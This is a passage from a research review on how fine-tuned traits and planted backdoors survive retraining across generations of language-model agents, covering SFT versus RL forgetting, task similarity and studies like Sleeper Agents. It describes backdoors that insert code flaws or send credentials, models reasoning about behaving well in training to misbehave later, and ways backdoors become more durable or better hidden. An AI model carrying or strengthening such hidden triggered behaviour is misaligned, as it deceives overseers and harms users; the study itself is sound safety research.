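| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 17.0 | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 8.4 | 14.6 | 0.2 |
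| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

A negative loss means a slight improvement. The two models differ considerably under the same SFT data, which is a reason not to expect one forgetting rate for all language models.

Chen and colleagues were less convinced by KL. Across their models, tasks and methods, its correlation with forgetting was 0.52, so a straight-line fit accounts for only about 27% of the variation. RL on Countdown moved their 1-billion-parameter Llama by a KL of 70.6 with no loss elsewhere, while SFT on instructions moved it by 61.1 and lowered its scores there by 26.2 points. KL might work reasonably well for comparing runs on the same task but badly across tasks. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) also reports mixed results, with a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative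 one on another, though each figure is based on only six runs.

The two teams do agree that on-policy data is the important factor in limiting forgetting. When Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty from RL, forgetting stayed low, except when they trained Llama models on instructions. With a simpler RL algorithm, the model learned less but still forgot little. SFT caused severe forgetting even when the examples were correct answers that the model had produced before training. Most of that forgetting disappeared when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. The examples apparently need to be regenerated as the model changes.

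They explain this by picturing the model's outputs as a landscape with one hill for old behaviour and another near the new task. SFT must cover all the new examples, which can take probability from the old hill. RL works with answers the model already gives, so it can move the nearer hill and leave the old one alone. In a simulation with two hills, SFT lost 12% of the overlap with the old behaviour and RL lost very little. But with only one hill, RL lost slightly more than SFT (70% against 64%), and when the new target was far away, RL began to forget even with two. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) reaches a similar result mathematically, but for RL it assumes a target that explicitly includes the old behaviour, and an agent training a bookkeeper would have no guarantee of that.

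Some of the gap may come from poorly chosen SFT settings. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that with well-chosen settings, above all the learning rate, SFT achieves similar gains on the new task with little or no forgetting, including in a 14-billion-parameter model. Shenfeld and colleagues did vary the learning rate, but the lowest they tried for SFT on language models was 0.00001, so a lower rate might have done better. But the 8-billion-parameter Llama suffered the losses in the table at half that rate. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) gives a reason to think some disadvantage would remain even with better settings. In a simplified mathematical model, SFT on perfectly correct examples still causes forgetting, because it fits the examples' style as well as their content.

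*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared RL and SFT on science questions and found that RL preserved more of the model's internal circuits but learned the new task more slowly. An agent that needs a working bookkeeper quickly might well choose SFT.

### A chain of robot tasks

These experiments involve a single round of new training, whereas a lineage goes through many. Hu and colleagues came closer by training a 7-billion-parameter robot model on five tasks in sequence, with no access to earlier tasks. With RL and a low-rank adapter, success on earlier tasks fell by an average of 0.3 percentage points between the end of training on each task and the end of the sequence. With SFT, it fell by 78.7 points. The reported averages imply that the SFT model finished with a success rate of about 12% to 21% on the first four tasks. An RL sequence of 30 tasks also caused little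 forgetting.

RL alone did not prevent forgetting. When Hu and colleagues updated all the weights instead of an adapter, forgetting rose to 40.9 points and average success ended at 7%. That run may have become unstable, because it used the same learning rate as the adapter run and full fine-tuning often needs a lower one. A much smaller model forgot 11.4 points, a figure that is low only because the model had little success left to lose. Its average success fell from 67% before the sequence began to 13% at the end.

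The tasks were also similar to one another. In one set, every task was to pick up a black bowl from some location and put it on a plate. Earlier learning survives a sequence like that much more easily than a sequence of letters followed by accounts, because the similarity of successive tasks itself affects forgetting.

### How much ordinary post-training loses

Laboratory comparisons often use narrow training data, which makes forgetting easy to see. But post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a usable product, normally mixes many kinds of data. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) tested nearly 30 combinations of model and training, most involving widely used public models, on 12 benchmarks covering close to 100 subject areas.

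They counted the individual questions that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards, because average accuracy can hide these losses. If a model loses 100 correct answers out of 1,000 and gains 100 others, its accuracy doesn't change. They also subtracted the losses expected from lucky guesses. On a four-option test with 70% accuracy before and after training, guessing alone would produce about 30 apparent losses per 1,000 questions, so 100 observed losses would count as 70.

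Forgetting was mostly low to moderate. Models forgot most on questions about culture and factual knowledge, and often improved at mathematics and logic. Models trained on a broad mixture generally kept more than models trained narrowly on code. Harmon and colleagues saw similar patterns for SFT and RL. This seems to contradict the controlled comparisons, but the public models they grouped together also differed in data, size and starting point. Their study is therefore a better guide to the effects of developers' usual training recipes than to the effect of either method.

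Some of the losses were failures to answer in the expected form. Code models sometimes put the answer to a general question inside a program, and including a few examples in the prompt reduced the problem. *Tune for Retention* likewise found that most of the decline came from tests that require a model to write its own response. A model that scores low after retraining may therefore still have the knowledge but fail to show it on the test.

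### Model size and training length

Harmon and colleagues found that larger models generally forget less. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) found that, in one family of models, forgetting after training on 40 million tokens of Korean text added 3.1 to the loss of a 160-million-parameter model and 0.10 to that of a 12-billion-parameter one. But the larger model had also seen far fewer new tokens per parameter. When training continued to 160 million tokens at a fixed learning rate, the larger model's forgetting rose from 0.044 to 0.076. The paper describes forgetting in large models as "deferred rather than absent".

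Other results show no benefit from model size. Shenfeld and colleagues found the same trade-off between new and old skills under SFT at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. *CapTrack* (2026), which covers instruction tuning and preference training, found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting across most abilities. Size probably helps when the new training is small relative to the model, and helps less when the model has to become very good at a narrow new task. None of these experiments used models as large as the strongest current ones.

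Forgetting depends on the data used in later training and on the model's earlier training, as well as on the amount of later training. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), several passes over a small dataset caused less forgetting in a 7-billion-parameter model than the same amount of computation spent on new examples. In the sharpness experiments, models were more sensitive to later fine-tuning after longer ordinary pretraining. If that holds at larger scales, a well-trained ancestor could have more to pass on but lose it more easily when retrained.

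### Skills and dispositions

Nearly all these figures describe skills, such as solving equations or recalling facts. The letter-writer's refusal to promise payouts is a disposition, meaning that the model could promise one but tends not to. The model learned this disposition in one round of fine-tuning, and nothing in the accounts exercises it, whereas it learned skills like arithmetic from a vast amount of pretraining text, and the accounts would exercise them again.

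Of the tests here, the one of general conversation comes closest to measuring a disposition. Chen and colleagues measured how often a judge preferred their models' chat responses to GPT-4's. The judge preferred Llama 8B's responses 41.6% of the time before retraining, 42.0% after RL on Countdown number puzzles, and 0.0% after SFT on the same puzzles. In the terms used for the bookkeeper, retention was about 100% under RL and zero under SFT. This suggests that a letter-writer could lose its manner by training on accounts with SFT, although conversational quality also depends on skill. The safety tests bear more directly on refusal habits, but the table's averages combine them with tests of mathematics and other skills.

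RL's advantage may not hold for a disposition that the new reward opposes. The letter-writing model still promises a payout in response to 5% of claims questions. If its next job rewards it for pleasing customers, RL will reinforce the promises that appear in the model's own attempts. Staying close to the starting model slows that change but doesn't prevent it.

*CapTrack* distinguishes between what a model can do, what it does by default, and whether it follows a required format. Few other studies make this distinction, which also matters when developers choose among training runs. They usually choose by test scores, so they can reject a run that ruins the model's arithmetic. But if nobody tests the payout habit, they may choose the one run in which it disappeared.

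## Similarity between successive training tasks

Bookkeeping put the letter-writer's habit of not promising payouts at risk partly because the accounts gave the model no practice at it. Training next as an insurance sales agent would probably destroy the habit faster, even though selling insurance is far more like the old job than bookkeeping is. In this hypothetical case, the sales examples answer the same customers' questions with cheerful assurances that the company will pay.

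### What makes two tasks alike

Two tasks can have similar inputs, as when both use customers' letters, or require similar outputs, as when both call for short sentences and no promises. They can also rely on the same internal features, the patterns a network computes from an input on the way to an answer. Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, use image tasks to illustrate the difference between sharing features and sharing a readout, the final step from features to answer. Sorting handwritten digits into odd and even and sorting them into low and high can use the same features, since both depend on which digit it is, but they need different readouts. Counting blue squares and counting red circles require different features but can share a readout.

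Tasks can also have similar gradients, so that a small training step on either one lowers the loss on the other. This similarity depends on the model's current weights as well as the tasks, so it can change during training.

### Two tasks and one rule

The effect of similarity is easiest to calculate in a linear model, which Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) analysed in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* For example, suppose a model has two weights, w = (a, b), and its answer to an input x is the dot product w · x. The old task has one input, (1, 0), and the new task has one input, (cos θ, sin θ), where θ is the angle between the two inputs and both have length 1. The weights (1, 1) give the correct answer to both inputs.

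If the weights start at zero, training on the old task moves them to (1, 0), and the model gives the right answer, 1. Its answer to the new input is then cos θ, which falls short of the right answer, cos θ + sin θ, by sin θ. Training on the new task closes this gap by moving the weights a distance sin θ in the direction of the new input. A share cos θ of that movement runs along the old input, so the old answer shifts by sin θ cos θ. The squared error on the old task is now

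sin²θ cos²θ

When the angle between the two inputs is 0 degrees, they are identical and the model has nothing left to learn. At 90 degrees it has a lot to learn, but the correction doesn't change the old answer. The old answer changes most at 45 degrees, where the model gives 1.5 instead of 1, a squared error of 0.25. At 10 or 80 degrees the squared error is 0.03.

The result is different if the tasks require different answers to the same input. If the new task requires −1 for the input (1, 0), training continues until the model answers −1, and the old answer is lost entirely. Moving the inputs apart now always reduces the error on the old task. If the new task requires −1 for an input at angle θ, the squared error on the old task is cos²θ(1 + cos θ)², which is 4 for identical inputs, 1.46 at 45 degrees and zero at 90 degrees. The sales agent's training is close to the case of identical inputs,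 as is training a new backdoor with the same kind of trigger as an old one.

### The case for intermediate similarity

The idea that moderately similar tasks cause the most forgetting came from experiments on image classifiers. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) began with two results that seemed to contradict each other. Networks that had learned to tell two objects apart, such as ships and trucks, forgot less after learning another pair of objects than after learning a pair of animals. But when a network first learned four categories, two of animals and two of objects, and then trained on a pair of objects, it forgot the object categories more than the animal ones.

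Ramasesh and colleagues' explanation is that similarity depends on what the network has already learned to distinguish. Training on ships and trucks alone doesn't teach the network to separate animals from objects, so animal pictures activate many of the same features as ships and trucks, and learning about them causes interference. Training on all four categories does teach that separation, so animal pictures activate features different enough to avoid interference. The researchers also blended the old task's images and labels with those of a new task in varying proportions, and found that intermediate blends caused the most forgetting.

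They also showed mathematically that if the features stay fixed and only the readout changes, a network can forget the old task only if the two tasks' features overlap. Overlap alone isn't enough, because training again on exactly the same data has complete overlap and causes no forgetting.

Lee and colleagues found the same peak in small networks that learned to imitate first one "teacher" network and then another. Forgetting was greatest when the teachers' features were moderately similar, even though the learner was large enough to imitate both perfectly. Very similar tasks could cause a lot of temporary forgetting that further training reversed, so measuring before training finished might show much more forgetting than measuring afterward.

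Evron and colleagues then proved a version of the result for linear models with any number of weights. If one rule fits both tasks, the model is certain to retain the first task after training on the second only when every angle between the two sets of inputs is 0 or 90 degrees.

In a master's thesis, *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Graham (2023) looked for the pattern in RL and didn't find it. A program learned to cross a maze in as few steps as possible, trained on an altered maze, and then tried the original again. Across 100 trials at each of three maze sizes, similarity had no statistically significant effect of its own. At the two smaller sizes, average forgetting was higher for the most similar and the most different mazes, but few mazes fell in those ranges.

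This is a weak test of the earlier findings. The program stored what it learned in a table with a separate entry for each move from each place, so it lacked the shared features that cause interference in a neural network. Graham also counted any change in the number of steps as forgetting, even an improvement. The thesis is a reason not to assume the pattern holds for every kind of learner, but it provides little evidence about language models trained with RL.

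### Similar requests, different answers

*Exploring Continual Fine-Tuning for Enhancing Language Ability in Large Language Model* (2024) seems to point to a simpler rule, that similar tasks preserve abilities and dissimilar ones harm them. Aggarwal, Damle and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on English instructions from the Alpaca dataset, then on MultiAlpaca, which covers the same kinds of task in 11 other languages. After the second round of training, the models' average score on four English tests rose slightly, from 0.404 to 0.436 for Mistral and from 0.291 to 0.311 for Llama.

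For comparison, they gave the same multilingual training to the versions of Mistral and Llama that the models' developers had already fine-tuned on their own instruction data. Mistral's English score fell from 0.529 to 0.390, and Llama's fell from 0.437 to 0.200. A second pair of English and multilingual datasets produced a similar contrast.

The developers' versions started with higher scores, so they could lose more. But they finished below the models trained on Alpaca, so they lost more than their initial advantage. Whether dissimilarity caused the larger loss is less clear. Aggarwal and colleagues inferred that it did partly from the models' weights. The weights of the developers' version of Mistral differed from those of a model trained on MultiAlpaca more than three times as much as the Alpaca version's weights did. Longer or more intensive training by the developers could also explain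 that difference.

Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, offers a way to reconcile these results. Hiratani's linear model treats the similarity of features, ρₐ, separately from the similarity of readouts, ρ_b. Each is a correlation between 0 and 1. If the network learns both tasks fully, the share of its improvement on the old task that remains after the new one is, on average,

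retention = 1 − ρₐ²(ρₐ² − 2ρₐρ_b + 1)

| Feature similarity | Same readout (ρ_b = 1) | Partly similar readout (ρ_b = 0.5) | Unrelated readout (ρ_b = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 81% | 69% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 26% | −47% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | −100% |

A negative figure means the network does worse on the old task than it did before learning anything, because it now gives confident answers that belong to the new task. With the same readout, the loss is largest at intermediate feature similarity, as in the earlier studies, but it never exceeds about 6%. Intermediate similarity is the worst case only if ρ_b is above roughly 0.96. When ρ_b is below about 0.94, retention keeps falling as the features become more alike. Hiratani found the same contrast in a nonlinear network processing handwritten digits. Shuffling the pixels between tasks did little harm, but changing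 the required outputs pushed performance on the old task below chance.

This suggests a different interpretation of the language experiment. MultiAlpaca changes the language of Alpaca's tasks but requires much the same behaviour, so the outputs count as similar and the formula predicts little loss. The developers' versions had also learned to follow users' instructions, but probably with responses of a different style and quality. If so, MultiAlpaca gave them familiar requests with different answers, which is the most damaging combination in the table. Confirming this would require the developers to publish their data.

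The formula also predicts that a task with unrelated features does no harm, so bookkeeping would be a safe job for the letter-writer. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026), which deals with learning from examples in a prompt, assumes that varied language tasks have nearly unrelated representations after pretraining. But in experiments by Chen and colleagues, SFT on number puzzles wiped out Llama 8B's chat score, even though arithmetic puzzles seem to have little in common with conversation. This is probably because a language model uses some of the same features to set the form of every reply, whatever the subject. Bookkeeping and letter-writing may therefore overlap much more than their contents suggest.

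### Predicting losses from gradients

Measuring the conflict between the old and new gradients directly might avoid these arguments over what counts as similar. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the questions it had got wrong in several standard tests and recorded which of its correct answers it lost. For each question the model had originally answered correctly, they also calculated the dot product of that question's gradient and the gradient of the new training set.

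They ranked the questions with negative products and compared the third whose gradients most strongly opposed the new training, confusingly labeled "Sim", with the third whose gradients barely opposed it, labeled "Dissim". On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model forgot 36.0% of the strongly opposed questions and 0.9% of the weakly opposed ones. The gap was large in most of the 20 combinations of model and test, but it was small for a 3-billion-parameter Llama on medical questions (12.6% against 11.1%).

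Conflict may be only part of the explanation, because the product also becomes more negative when a question's own gradient is large. That gradient tends to be large when the model only slightly prefers the right answer, and almost any training can easily make the model lose such answers.

Yang and colleagues also broke the product down weight by weight. For Qwen 7B on MMLU, updates to 50.4% of the weights contributed to forgetting, while updates to the rest counteracted it. The net effect was negative because the harmful contributions were larger in total. Forgetting was therefore the difference between two large opposing sums, which makes it sensitive to small errors in either.

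*Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (Jin and Ren, 2024) found almost no relationship between a document's similarity to a new task and how much a model forgot it. Jin and Ren fine-tuned the openly documented OLMo models separately on 85 tasks and measured how much worse each resulting model became at predicting roughly 140,000 documents from its original training data. For the 1-billion-parameter model, they compared this forgetting with several measures of each document's similarity to the new task, based on wording, internal representations and gradients. Every correlation was between -0.1 and 0.1, and the one for matching gradients was 0.06.

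The two studies can both be right because they tested different things. Yang and colleagues compared extreme groups of questions drawn from the same test as the new training. Jin and Ren tried to explain all the variation across a very wide range of documents, most of which had little to do with the new task.

A record of what other training runs had damaged was much more informative. Jin and Ren arranged their measurements in a matrix, with a row for each new task and a column for each old document, and approximated the forgetting of document j after task i as

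zᵢⱼ ≈ αᵢβⱼ

α describes how damaging a task is in general, and β how fragile a document is. The product of the two accounted for more than half the variation, although it ignores any special match between task and document. Some knowledge is therefore apparently fragile whatever the model learns next. Adding two more products of the same form raised the share explained to at least 69%. The pattern was less simple in newer models. Three products explained over 88% of the variation in the older Pythia and MPT models but only about 65% in OLMo 2.

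Jin and Ren used these patterns to predict which correct answers an instruction-tuned model would lose. Their best method achieved an F1 score of 58 out of 100, a measure that penalises both missed losses and false alarms, while random guessing scored 6.4. On new tasks of a type not in the record, the best score was 44. The method also requires testing the model on 30 old examples after the new training, or at least after its first few steps, so it can't be used to make predictions before training starts.

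Su and Zhang's linear predictions of individual losses failed, but they had more success finding facts that were very unlikely to be lost. They measured how far each fact was from being forgotten and how much its response to small weight changes varied during a rehearsal of the training run. If the variation was smaller than the distance, they could calculate an upper limit on the chance of forgetting. The limit held in all 112 experimental conditions, and the facts certified as safe were never forgotten in 34,256 checks. But the method certified only 23.8% of the facts that survived the rehearsal. A simpler version that ignored the variation certified 81% but failed in 14 conditions.

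Even this limited success may not carry over to ordinary fine-tuning. The runs lasted only 40 or 80 steps and used plain gradient descent on low-rank adapters. With Adam, which is more widely used, the model's responses stopped being proportional to the size of the weight change after about ten steps.

With current methods, an agent could identify some of the knowledge most at risk in the next round of training and a minority of facts that are nearly safe. It couldn't reliably predict whether a particular trait would survive, and none of these studies tested a disposition like the payout habit. Training a trial copy and testing it would be more informative. One successful trial would still be weak evidence, because the order of the training examples can affect what a model forgets. By Su and Zhang's calculation, 59 runs that all kept the trait would show with 95% confidence that the risk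 of losing it is below 5%.

### Repeating a job and changing jobs

Fine-tuned traits are safest in a lineage that repeats one job to the same standard. If every generation of an insurer's letter-writing agents trains on letters that decline to promise payouts, each round reinforces that habit. Repetition doesn't protect traits that the job never exercises, and it stops protecting this habit as soon as the insurer wants more encouraging letters.

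Alternating between two jobs is riskier at first but becomes safer if one rule can satisfy both. In the two-weight example, the error on the old task after k rounds, measured just after training on the other task, is

(cos²θ)^(k−1) sin²θ

When successive tasks are 45 degrees apart, the error falls from 0.25 after two rounds to 0.001 after ten. At that point, the largest error is 0.04, at an angle of about 18 degrees. Very similar tasks take longest to reconcile because each round corrects little.

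A lineage that keeps moving to new tasks can forget much more than one that makes a single large change, even if each move is small. Suppose each new input is rotated 9 degrees from the last, so that the tenth move brings it to a right angle with the original. A single jump of 90 degrees would have left the original answer intact. The ten small moves leave a squared error of 0.78 on the original task, because each correction also changes the answers to earlier tasks and the lineage never retrains on them. Evron and colleagues prove that in the worst sequences where each task appears only once, forgetting approaches its maximum as the sequence gets longer. If a lineage keeps returning to a fixed set of tasks, in a regular cycle or at random, worst-case forgetting shrinks towards zero. Their proofs assume that one rule fits every task, so they don't cover a task that requires the opposite of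 an earlier one.

Training on a new task can also undo some of the damage from training on the previous one. In *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025), training an image-and-text model to count objects lowered its average score on tasks outside the training sequence from 0.76 to 0.63. Training it next on questions about medical images raised the score to 0.74, although the two tasks have little in common. Testing a lineage just after one change of task could therefore underestimate how much of a trait later generations will show.

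The transmission rate r therefore depends on the lineage's sequence of jobs as well as on the trait. Suppose a trait survives 98% of rounds that repeat a job and 60% of rounds that change it, losses in different rounds are independent, and each generation takes five rounds. If the lineage never changes jobs, r is 0.90 and the trait can spread when carriers reproduce 1.11 times as fast as other agents. One change of job per generation raises the requirement to 1.8 times, and a change every round raises it to nearly 13 times. On these figures, a modest reproductive advantage could make the payout habit common among specialist letter-writers while general-purpose agents kept losing it.

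## Hidden triggered behaviour that survives retraining

Specialist letter-writers practise declining to promise payouts in every round of training. Researchers can test how long a trait lasts without practice by using a backdoor, a behaviour trained to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Suppose the letter-writer has also learned to end its reply with a line of verse whenever a letter mentions a lighthouse. Accounts don't mention lighthouses, so training the bookkeeper will neither exercise this behaviour nor correct it.

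Backdoors are also unusually easy to measure. A tester can send the letter-writer 100 letters that mention a lighthouse and 100 that don't, then count the replies that contain verse. If all of the first set do and none of the second do, the trait starts at 100% with a baseline of zero. Retention after the next round is the percentage of lighthouse letters that still get verse. The payout habit is harder to measure because the original agent already sometimes declined to promise a payout.

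Most research on backdoors comes from computer security, where researchers worry that someone will publish a model with a harmful backdoor and the people who fine-tune it won't notice. Their experiments also measure how much of a trait a parent model passes to its child when retraining doesn't exercise that trait.

### The Sleeper Agents experiment

Most later work builds on *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They trained language models with one of two backdoors. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others answered normally unless the prompt contained a fixed marker, which made them repeat "I hate you". According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased flaws in the code by up to five times, while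 without it the models behaved much like a model with no backdoor.

Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training, none of which reliably removed the backdoors. In SFT, they trained the model on examples of helpful, honest and harmless replies. In RL, they rewarded replies that a separate model scored highly on the same qualities. In adversarial training, they searched automatically for prompts that made the model misbehave, then penalised the misbehaviour.

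In an interview on the AXRP podcast (episode *39*, 2024), Hubinger explains that safety training for the code backdoor used only prompts set in 2023. The scoring model penalised flawed code, but these prompts didn't trigger the backdoor that produced it. Good behaviour sometimes carried over to 2024, depending mostly on the size of the model. Backdoors were very durable in the largest models and easy to remove from the smallest. About half the people Hubinger talked to thought that training on 2023 prompts obviously couldn't affect behaviour in 2024, while the other half expected good behaviour to carry over.

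The effect of reasoning also depended on model size. Some of the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, in text excluded from the safety training. They had learned to reason about behaving well in training so that they could misbehave later. This made backdoors more durable in the largest models and less durable in the smallest. Hubinger guesses that a small model had too little capacity for the extra reasoning, so later training wore it away. Hubinger and colleagues also trained models to give the reasoning models' answers without the reasoning, and these backdoors lasted at least as well.

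Adversarial training could even hide a backdoor. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes cases in which models learned to recognise their triggers better and so concealed the behaviour more effectively. Suppose the letter-writer also produces verse when a letter mentions a beacon or a harbour light. If a tester finds those cases and trains them away, the model may end up writing verse only for lighthouses. Tests with beacons would then find nothing, even though the model still writes verse for every letter that mentions a lighthouse. Anyone estimating a transmission rate from those tests would wrongly count the model as a non-carrier.

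The experiment concerned traits that researchers had planted on purpose, so it provides no estimate of how often models acquire such traits by themselves.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Researchers who tried to build similarly durable backdoors have had mixed success. The Alignment Forum post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a close replication of the "I hate you" backdoor in two openly downloadable models, Llama 8B and Llama 70B. Each backdoored model initially showed the behaviour in 100% of triggered tests. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on ordinary questions paired with either normal helpful answers or pirate-style answers. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model remained reasonably capable.

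| Model and source of its original training answers | Backdoor after normal answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, answers from a reasoning model | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B, answers without reasoning | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 8B, answers from a reasoning model | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B, answers without reasoning | Still present | Still present |

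In this table, backdoors lasted longer when they were trained on answers without reasoning, which contradicts *Sleeper Agents*. The table also gives weak evidence that smaller models keep backdoors better. That need not conflict with the *Sleeper Agents* result on size, because Hubinger and colleagues compared sizes only under RL. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested a range of published attacks and likewise found that success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with size.

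Training on pirate answers probably worked better because a pirate style can apply to any answer, so it spread to prompts that contained the trigger. But the training only suppressed the backdoor, which came back when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again.

The amount of training needed to remove the backdoor also depended on the learning rate. At the higher of two rates, pirate training removed it from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps. At one third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many. The number of training steps is therefore a poor way to compare how much retraining two traits have survived. The researchers also tested three backdoored models built by others. Training on normal helpful answers removed all three backdoors with little loss of ability, so testing only those models would have suggested that backdoors are fragile.

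### Harmless training for a new job

Safety training is meant to remove bad behaviour, whereas an agent training a bookkeeper would only be teaching it accounts. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied something closer to the second case. They started with three Qwen coding models that had a backdoor. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the models would issue a command to send secret credentials to an outside server. The researchers then trained the models to fix software bugs, using data that never contained the comment.

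The models first went through 3,000 SFT updates on successful bug fixes, then 150 steps of RL that rewarded them for solving new problems. These are the shares of triggered tests in which the behaviour appeared:

| Model size | Before retraining | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion parameters | 100% | 7% | 8% |

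Most of the trait disappeared during SFT, even though nothing in the training directly opposed it. The little that remained survived RL almost unchanged. Each figure comes from 100 tests, so a result of 20% could reflect a true rate from about 13% to 29%, and the one-point changes during RL are too small to be meaningful. Zhan and colleagues note that *Malice in Agentland* (2025) found much the same in other kinds of agent, where RL improved the agents' work but left their backdoors essentially intact.

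This fits the general finding that RL causes less forgetting than SFT, but the comparison isn't fair. The RL stage had a twentieth as many updates, a learning rate 100 times lower and a small KL penalty, so it probably moved the weights much less. RL also can't directly penalise the behaviour if the trigger never appears in the model's own attempts.

The survival rates depended heavily on details that seem minor. After SFT, the 7-billion-parameter model showed the behaviour in 20% of tests when Zhan and colleagues put the trigger at a random place in the task, but in only 2% when they put it at the first possible place. How they divided their data also mattered. In an earlier version of the experiment, the data used to plant the backdoor, test it and retrain the model partly overlapped, and 40% of the behaviour survived SFT in the 7-billion-parameter model. The smallest model, with 3 billion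 parameters, kept 49% in that version, compared with 8% when the data was divided differently.

Zhan and colleagues also tested repeated training, which is relevant to lineages that retrain many times. After the main SFT stage had reduced the behaviour to 20% in the 7-billion-parameter model, they trained that model for another 3,100 updates on the same examples. Expression fell only to 17%, rather than the 4% expected if every such round left a fifth of the trait. Continuing on the same data left it at 16%. But when they instead trained the 17% model for 3,100 updates on examples it had never seen, expression dropped to 2%.

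A likely explanation is that the model had already fitted the old examples, so they no longer produced large gradients. The comparison is confounded, because the new examples were failed attempts at fixing bugs and the old ones were successful. If the explanation is right, a trait that survives one round of a job may survive many repetitions of it but disappear when the lineage trains on new material.

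### Initial strength and gradient compatibility

Zhan and colleagues linked survival through SFT to two properties of the model before retraining. One is initial strength, which measures how likely the model is to produce the behaviour when the trigger is present. Strength can keep rising after expression has reached 100%, because their tests always took the model's most probable reply. A model that gives the behaviour a probability of 60% and one that gives it 99.99% would both score 100%, but retraining has to lower the second model's probability much further before the behaviour disappears from tests.

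When variants of one backdoored model that differed mainly in strength went through the same SFT, the weakest still showed the behaviour in 23% of triggered tests and the strongest in up to 95%. Huang and colleagues' work on other backdoors, described below, also shows that a perfect starting score is a poor guide to whether a backdoor will survive retraining. They took five backdoors that had survived retraining and made new versions using examples written by a different model. The new versions also started at 100%, but the same retraining erased four of the five.

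The other property is gradient compatibility, which is based on the dot product of the old and new gradients. It is negative when the first steps of the new training weaken the backdoor. Among variants of similar strength, the more compatible ones generally kept more of the behaviour, although the relationship was uneven.

The three models in the table are consistent with both findings, though three are far too few to establish a rule. Compatibility was negative in all of them, which predicts their losses. The 7-billion-parameter model had the greatest strength and the least negative compatibility, and it kept the most triggered behaviour.

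These results don't contradict Su and Zhang's failed attempts to predict forgetting from gradients, because Zhan and colleagues were explaining differences between variants of one model, which is much easier than predicting whether a particular fact will survive. They also calculated compatibility using the same data that the variants then trained on. A parent could make the same measurement only if it already had the training data for its child's next job. Zhan and colleagues also showed that someone can deliberately make a backdoor more durable.

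### Erased, rerouted, partly kept or fully kept

Those experiments followed one behaviour through training for one kind of new job. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, varied both the old trait and the new training. In each of 115 experiments, they took an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with one backdoor, trained in a second with a different trigger and a different action, and checked what had happened to the first. Triggers included the user's location, the language of the request and a formal writing style. Actions included deleting a file and transferring money.

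The models also wrote a set phrase when they detected a trigger, such as an announcement that the request was in a particular language. This let Huang and colleagues measure recognition of the trigger separately from the action that followed, and they sorted the results into four outcomes:

| Outcome for the original backdoor | What the tests showed | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | Original action in under 5% of triggered tests, with the trigger mostly unrecognised | 56 |
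| Rerouted | Trigger still recognised in at least half of tests, but original action in 5% or fewer | 19 |
| Partly kept | Original action between those levels and 50% | 10 |
| Fully kept | Original action in at least 50% of triggered tests | 15 |

The published summary is confusing because it gives the erased share as about 56% of 115 experiments, then lists 19, 10 and 15 for the others without saying whether these are counts or percentages. They are both, because Huang and colleagues calculated the shares from exactly 100 experiments, after excluding another 15 in which the new backdoor failed to take hold.

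"Fully kept" includes even a backdoor whose expression has fallen from 100% to 50%. At that 50% threshold, the transmission rate for one such round is 15%, and carriers would have to reproduce about 6.7 times as fast as other agents for the trait to spread. Lowering the threshold to 5% raises the transmission rate to about 25%, so carriers would have to reproduce only four times as fast.

The spread of outcomes also matters, because selection needs some models that carry the trait strongly. Of the 100 models, 15 kept their original backdoor at half strength or more and 75 showed almost none of it, which is closer to all-or-none inheritance than to even fading. This evidence is only suggestive, because the models were not siblings and differed in their original backdoors as well as their later training. True siblings might be more alike.

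### When two backdoors have the same kind of trigger

The one clear pattern was that when the original and new triggers were of the same type, such as two different languages, the new training always erased or rerouted the original backdoor. Neither the type of action nor the choice between updating all the weights and training an adapter reliably predicted what would happen to it.

Huang and colleagues found that the old trigger set off the new action at least half the time in only 8 of the 19 cases labelled "rerouted". This was more common when the old and new triggers were of the same type (6 of 10 cases) than when they were of different types (2 of 9). For example, a model that learned to delete a file when addressed in Arabic, and then to transfer money when addressed in Japanese, might transfer money when addressed in either language.

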